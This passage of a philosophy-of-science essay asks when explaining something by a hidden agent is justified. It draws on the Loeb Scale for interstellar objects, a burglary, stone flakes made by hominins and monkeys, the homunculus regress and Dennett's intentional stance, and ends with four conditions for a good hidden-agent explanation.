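Eldadi and colleagues proposed the Loeb Scale to make such judgements more systematic. It runs from 0, for an object consistent with known natural phenomena, to 10, for confirmed alien technology on course to strike the Earth with global consequences. An object at level 4 has enough anomalies to count as a possible sign of technology. They placed 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS at 4, and Borisov at 0.

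The rating of 3I/ATLAS is hard to defend even by the scale's own rules. To reach level 4, an object must first meet the criteria for level 3, which include an acceleration far too large for escaping gas to explain. Nobody had yet measured such an acceleration for 3I/ATLAS. The criteria for level 4 also include an orbit aligned with those of the planets. Loeb first suggested the scale in July 2025, when astronomers already knew that 3I/ATLAS had such an orbit, so the object could hardly fail that part of the test.

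*Evolving the Loeb Scale* (Trivedi and Loeb, 2025) presents a later version that gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, based on how far it departs from what we expect of natural objects in the solar system. These numbers are combined into one score, with extra weight for certain pairs. This makes the judgement easier to repeat, but the score measures only how odd the object would be if it were natural. A comet that formed around another star may well differ from the solar system's comets, and so score highly, without being any more likely to be a spacecraft.

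### Investigating a hypothesis without believing it

*When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026) summarises the arguments of two philosophers who think scientists dismiss alien explanations too quickly. Tim Lomas argues that scientists should not rule out such explanations in advance, because they already study other planets and space travel. William Lane holds that an alien explanation can be rational when the evidence in a particular case makes it relevant, and that the taboo against it is often social rather than based on evidence.

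Szocik and Loeb accept both this and Cowie's warning about unconceived alternatives. They reconcile the two by separating the decision to investigate a hypothesis from the decision to believe it. An object at level 4 may deserve more telescope time even if it is probably natural, because it will soon be gone and the observations could be valuable. They insist that the level is not a probability of alien origin.

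The distinction is sound. A doctor, for example, may order a scan for a tumour that the patient probably doesn't have. The distinction also answers part of premise 4, since someone who investigates an agent without believing in it still has good reason to keep looking for a mechanism. But it justifies investigating an alien hypothesis only if the hypothesis suggests an observation that could distinguish it from its rivals. Hewish's timing of the pulses was such an observation.

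Szocik and Loeb set much the same condition. They say investigators should state the leading natural explanations and any testable technological one, and work out what each implies for future observations and for data already collected. The aim is to test the models, "not merely to adjust them after each new observation". They also say special priority should end once natural explanations account for the observations well enough.

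By that rule, 3I/ATLAS should have lost its status as possible technology once astronomers had found its gas and measured its acceleration. IBTimes UK reports that Loeb kept it at level 4 when his list of anomalies had reached 15, while calling it "most likely a comet of natural origin". Szocik and Loeb give the same rating and say only that such priorities must stay open to revision.

Astronomers had other reasons to keep watching. *High-resolution optical spectroscopy reveals the distinctive volatile composition of the interstellar comet* (2026) describes a comet dominated by carbon dioxide gas, with proportions of heavy and light atoms unlike those in comets from our solar system. Those proportions suggest that it formed somewhere very cold and far away. Astronomers can also apply this explanation to the next interstellar comet they find, by measuring the same atoms and comparing its birthplace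 with this one's.

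## When a hidden agent is a good explanation

Police and archaeologists explain things by agents nobody saw, and they are often right. They know a great deal about the kind of agent they have in mind, whereas astronomers who look for aliens have never had one to study.

### A burglary

Suppose a family comes home from a weekend away to a broken kitchen window. A laptop, a camera, a jewellery box and some cash are missing, and everything else is in place. They conclude that a burglar has been in the house, although they don't know who it was.

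People already know what sort of being a burglar is. *True Believers*, by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), sets out the rules that people use, mostly without noticing, to work out what someone believes and wants. We assume that people know the facts that matter to them if they have had a chance to learn them. We also assume that they want ordinary things, such as food and comfort, and whatever they think will get them those things. If we credit someone with a bizarre desire, we need a special story to explain it.

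A burglar wants money, wants to stay out of prison, and has a human body, which can carry only so much and has to come in through an opening. The missing things should therefore be small and easy to sell. If the burglar broke the kitchen window, most of the glass should lie inside, but a few tiny fragments fly back towards anyone who breaks a window, so the burglar's clothes may have some on them. A burglar's knowledge is also limited, so if the thief took cash from inside a hollow book without disturbing the rest of the shelf, the family should suspect somebody who knew the house.

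Suppose the family would notice the loss of any of twenty things, and the four missing ones are the easiest to carry and sell. A burglar in a hurry might overlook one of them, so let the probability that he takes exactly these four be 1/10. There are 4,845 ways to choose four things from twenty, so a being with no preferences would take these four with a probability of 1/4,845. Their disappearance therefore favours the burglar over that being by a Bayes factor of about 485. Somebody could posit a spirit that loves laptops, cameras, jewellery and cash, but the missing things would be the only evidence of those tastes.

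The family would have reason to doubt the burglary if most of the glass lay outside, or if a cobweb still stretched across the window frame. If one of them had doubled the insurance on the jewellery a week earlier, the police would consider a different culprit.

Burglars can mislead police by wearing gloves, or by coming in with a stolen key and breaking the window on the way out, so hardly any single finding would refute the theory that there was a burglar. An unbroken cobweb across the supposed point of entry would still rule out entry there, whatever precautions the burglar took. Such precautions also take time and skill, and police know roughly how common they are, so a theory that needs several of them at once is less probable.

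### Stone flakes and the monkeys that make them

Archaeologists look for agents who died out long ago. In Africa they find sharp stone flakes up to about 2.9 million years old, in a style called Oldowan. They infer that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) made the flakes by hitting one stone with another. They don't need to posit a new kind of being, because they have hominin fossils from the same period. They also learn what a toolmaker has to do by making similar flakes themselves.

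Someone who wants sharp flakes has to strike near an edge where two faces of the stone meet at less than a right angle. Fine-grained stone then breaks in a smooth curve with shell-like ripples, a pattern called *conchoidal fracture*. A toolmaker also has a reason to keep turning the stone to find new edges, so later flakes should have scars from earlier ones and less of the stone's weathered outer surface, or cortex.

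Natural processes also break stones. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many people believed that crudely chipped flints from ancient gravels, known as eoliths, were the oldest tools. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule reported very similar chipping on flints that a machine had churned with chalk at a cement works. Emmitt, Masoud-Ansari and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for stone artifact identification*, add that trampling and heat can fracture stones, and that conchoidal fracture often, but not always, indicates deliberate manufacture.

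Wild monkeys pose a more serious difficulty because they hit stones with stones. Scientific American's *Wild Monkeys’ Stone “Tools” Force a Rethink of Human Uniqueness* describes 111 pieces of stone that bearded capuchins in Brazil had broken. The pieces had sharp edges and conchoidal fractures, and the monkeys had often struck several flakes from one rock. Nobody has seen these capuchins use a flake. They lick the broken stone, perhaps for its mineral dust, according to Scientific American's *Monkeys Make Stone “Tools” That Bear a Striking Resemblance*. The discovery cast doubt on whether people made the chipped stones from nearby Pedra Furada, which some archaeologists had taken as evidence of very early people in South America.

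Archaeologists can at least watch the monkeys and measure what they produce. In *Flake production* (2025), Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues studied yellow-breasted capuchins, which crack nuts by standing upright, lifting a stone to head height in both hands and slamming it down. The monkeys had left 357 pieces of stone, including 333 broken-off fragments. The researchers compared these, and similar pieces left by macaques in Thailand, with Oldowan flakes.

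The monkeys' flakes more often had cortex over the whole outer face and no scars from earlier flakes. They varied more in size and came from edges with larger and more variable angles, averaging 89 degrees for the capuchins. They also came mostly from one face of a stone, while Oldowan toolmakers more often worked on several. These differences make sense if the monkeys don't want flakes. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* points out that an ape cracking a nut, unlike a toolmaker, isn't trying to break the stone.

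A single flake is still weak evidence. Suppose that 70% of toolmakers' flakes and 30% of monkeys' flakes have scars from earlier flakes. One scarred flake then favours a toolmaker by a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If 14 of a site's 20 flakes are scarred, the six plain flakes cancel out six of the scarred ones, which leaves eight, and the Bayes factor is (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880. This overstates the evidence, since flakes from the same stone tend to be alike, but the calculation shows why archaeologists prefer to judge whole collections. Even whole collections can be hard to tell apart. When Proffitt and colleagues combined several measurements, the macaques' collection fell within the Oldowan range, though both monkey collections differed from Oldowan ones more than two million years old.

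Other evidence can help decide whether a toolmaker made the flakes. If they fit back on to hammerstones covered in nut-cracking damage, they are probably accidents. If the stone comes from far away, or nearby bones have cut marks, a toolmaker becomes more likely. Some bones from Dikika in Ethiopia have marks that may show butchery 3.34 million years ago, although archaeologists dispute this. Even genuine cut marks would show only that somebody used a sharp edge. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* mentions "naturaliths", naturally sharpened stones that hominins could have used before they learned to make their own.

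This method works worst for the earliest toolmakers. Proffitt and colleagues think hominins may have discovered flaking by accident while pounding food. If so, their first deliberate flakes probably looked much like accidental ones. In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (2021), Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues tested eleven chimpanzees that had no experience of the task. The chimpanzees' failure suggests that flaking doesn't come easily to apes, but it is only limited evidence about early hominins, which were different animals.

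Archaeologists can therefore be confident that someone made many of the later flakes on purpose, but they know much less about who made them. As *Free hand hitting of stone-like objects in wild gorillas* notes, toolmaking and the thinking behind it don't fossilize, and researchers still disagree about whether Oldowan toolmakers learned their technique from one another.

### A viewer inside the head

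People who infer a burglar or a toolmaker are inferring someone much like themselves. A hidden agent is harder to justify as an explanation of a mind, because the agent seems to need a mind of its own.

One possible explanation of sight is that the eyes send a picture to the brain and something in there looks at it. Philosophers call this inner viewer a *homunculus*, Latin for "little man". Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* describes popular books of the 1920s and 1930s that showed the brain as a set of offices where little men operated machines.

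If the little man sees as well as we do, we have to explain his sight too. A second little man inside his head would need a third inside his own, and so on for ever. Wherever we stopped, the last one would still have the whole ability we set out to explain.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle found a similar regress in a popular view of intelligent action, which he called the "intellectualist legend". On this view, people act intelligently only if they first consider a suitable rule and then apply it. A chef, for example, would silently recite a recipe before following it. But people can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly. Someone about to rescue a drowning man would be foolish to think of a recipe. To choose a suitable rule intelligently, the rescuer would first have to consider a rule for choosing rules, and before that another, and so on without end,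 so the rescuer could never act.

Ryle concluded that intelligence lies in how people do things. When a clown trips on purpose, at the right moment and without getting hurt, the audience admires the skill in the fall itself, not a second, invisible performance in his head.

The regress has force only if every inner step needs as much intelligence as the act it is meant to explain. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that inner steps can need less. In 1968 he imagined a little man in the head who ties our shoes by following a rulebook. Carrie Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* quotes his explanation that the little man only stands in for a system of instructions, which must not mention any "unanalyzed psychological processes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor still took Ryle's arguments very seriously, and Julia Tanney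 thinks Fodor's replies to them fail.

### Many inner agents, each less clever

Dennett developed this kind of reply in the 1970s. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes his description of how a programmer might make a computer understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the task among imaginary workers, such as one who remembers and one who evaluates, then divides each worker's job among several less clever workers. Eventually the workers only have to add two numbers or pick the larger one, and a machine can replace them.

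For a simpler example, suppose someone wants to find the heaviest of eight stones. A manager could give the job to seven assistants, each of whom compares two stones and passes on the heavier. Four assistants make the first comparisons, two compare the winners, and one compares the last pair. Together they can find the heaviest of the eight stones, which none of them can do alone. Each comparison is so simple that a balance could make it, and chutes could pass the stones along.

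This theory posits seven hidden agents to explain one ability, but it is a good explanation because each assistant leaves a smaller problem to solve. An inner viewer with full human sight would leave the whole problem unsolved. The series of smaller problems must also end in something that works without intelligence, since they could otherwise keep shrinking forever, like the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

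The American philosopher William Lycan defended the same strategy. Figdor reports that Lycan required the inner agents to be "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person they explain, and not just to repeat that person's abilities.

Figdor objects that an explanation can still be useful when the parts share an ability with the whole. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Psychologists have likewise used the same mathematical model of learning for whole animals and for groups of nerve cells, describing both as predicting what will happen next. If such explanations are acceptable, there is no need to insist on ever simpler homunculi, which Figdor thinks add nothing to the explanation.

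The examples show that repeating an ability is sometimes harmless. But we understand vibration from the equations that describe it, and we would learn little just from hearing that smaller things vibrate too. Figdor accepts that we need this kind of understanding and thinks psychologists are beginning to provide it. In one model, a person choosing between two answers gathers unreliable evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of them. This suggests a weaker requirement than Lycan's. An inner agent may have some of the abilities of the whole, as long as we can investigate those abilities in some other way.

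Dennett later changed his mind about where the series ends. He had treated nerve cells as obedient clerks, but in *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) describes them as competing for energy and influence. He says he had stopped "at least one step too early", and that the truly mindless parts are inside the cells. Gessell and De Brigard warn that if we divide memory into a part that stores and a part that retrieves, but the cells pursue their own aims, the brain may contain nothing that matches either part. That would be a problem for many theories of memory, but it also shows that claims about inner agents of this kind can turn out to be wrong.

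### When it pays to treat something as an agent

Dennett also gave a more general account of when it makes sense to treat something as an agent. We can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or from what somebody designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. Or we can assume it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. He called this third method the *intentional stance*.

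Dennett uses a story about a telephone call to show how useful it is to predict behavior by treating people as agents. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, confirms that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to buy some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to follow a vast number of particles, including those in the brakes that prevent a collision five miles away.

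Attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern is useless. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew it would not move, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Explaining every biological fact as God's will has the same fault.

Dennett's argument about what it is to have beliefs also suggests a test for hidden agents. Treating something as an agent is justified when it predicts better than the alternatives and the predictions don't take too much work or rely too heavily on improbable assumptions.

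Suppose chess moves appear on a screen, and we want to know whether they come from a player who is trying to win or a device that picks legal moves at random. In a typical position, perhaps 30 moves are legal and six are sensible. Before each move, we list the six sensible ones. A good player will almost always choose one of them, while the random device does so one time in five. If the first four moves are all on our lists, they favour a player by a Bayes factor of about 5⁴, or 625. Even if we started with odds of 100 to 1 against a player, we should now think a player about six times as probable as the device, because the player hypothesis predicted the moves so much better.

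Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett's standard is too easy to meet. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. This description works, but it adds nothing for anyone who knows how the switch responds to temperature. Bennett proposes a *unity condition*, under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they connect episodes that would otherwise have little in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical is enough to explain the waving. If it gets food in many ways, in response to many different signs, "it wants food" may be the only thing that connects these episodes.

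This correction is useful, but hidden agents raise a further problem, because we don't yet know that they exist. We can see the thermostat and the sea creature, so we are only asking how to describe them. Villagers who think that a disease spirit hates dirt may predict illness better than their neighbours, and may connect many cases of it, even though the spirit doesn't exist. Dennett's test could justify them in cleaning their houses, but they need evidence that such beings exist before they conclude that there is a spirit.

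### Four conditions and Faustus's demons

These cases suggest four conditions for a good explanation by a hidden agent:

1. There is independent evidence that agents of this kind exist.
2. Whoever proposes the agent states its limits before seeing the results.
3. The same agent explains several effects.
4. The agent and its way of acting are open to further analysis.

Each condition addresses one of the four premises of the argument against positing separate agents. If the agent has stated limits, evidence can count against it. If it has several effects, it can help us predict the next one. Independent evidence supports the assumptions that the agent adds, and if the agent is open to analysis, people have a reason to keep looking for a mechanism.

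An explanation can be worth testing without meeting all four. Hewish had no independent evidence of aliens, but he had said they would live on a planet, so he could look for its Doppler shift and find out that he was probably wrong. Le Verrier had never seen Neptune, but he had good evidence that planets exist. Independent evidence matters more for deciding what to believe than for deciding what to investigate.

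The demons in the dialogue by Rogers fail the first condition completely. The only evidence for them is friction itself.

They fail the second too, because Faustus adds their limits only as he needs them. If he had said at the start that friction falls only when demons drown or somebody wipes them away, dry graphite powder would have refuted him, because it makes a stiff lock turn more easily even though nothing can drown in it.

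The demon explanation does somewhat better on the third condition, since one kind of demon accounts for several effects. But it doesn't connect friction with anything else, whereas the physicist's law already connects friction with weight, and Bowden and Tabor linked it to the hardness of metals.

Faustus also explains simple behavior with clever agents. To hold a brick still, his demons have to sense how hard someone is pushing and push back exactly as hard, which is more sophisticated than anything the brick does. Had Faustus asked how they do this, he might have replaced each demon with something simpler, such as a tiny bump on the table that bends under a push until it gives way. That would have given him part of a physicist's account of friction, which doesn't need demons.
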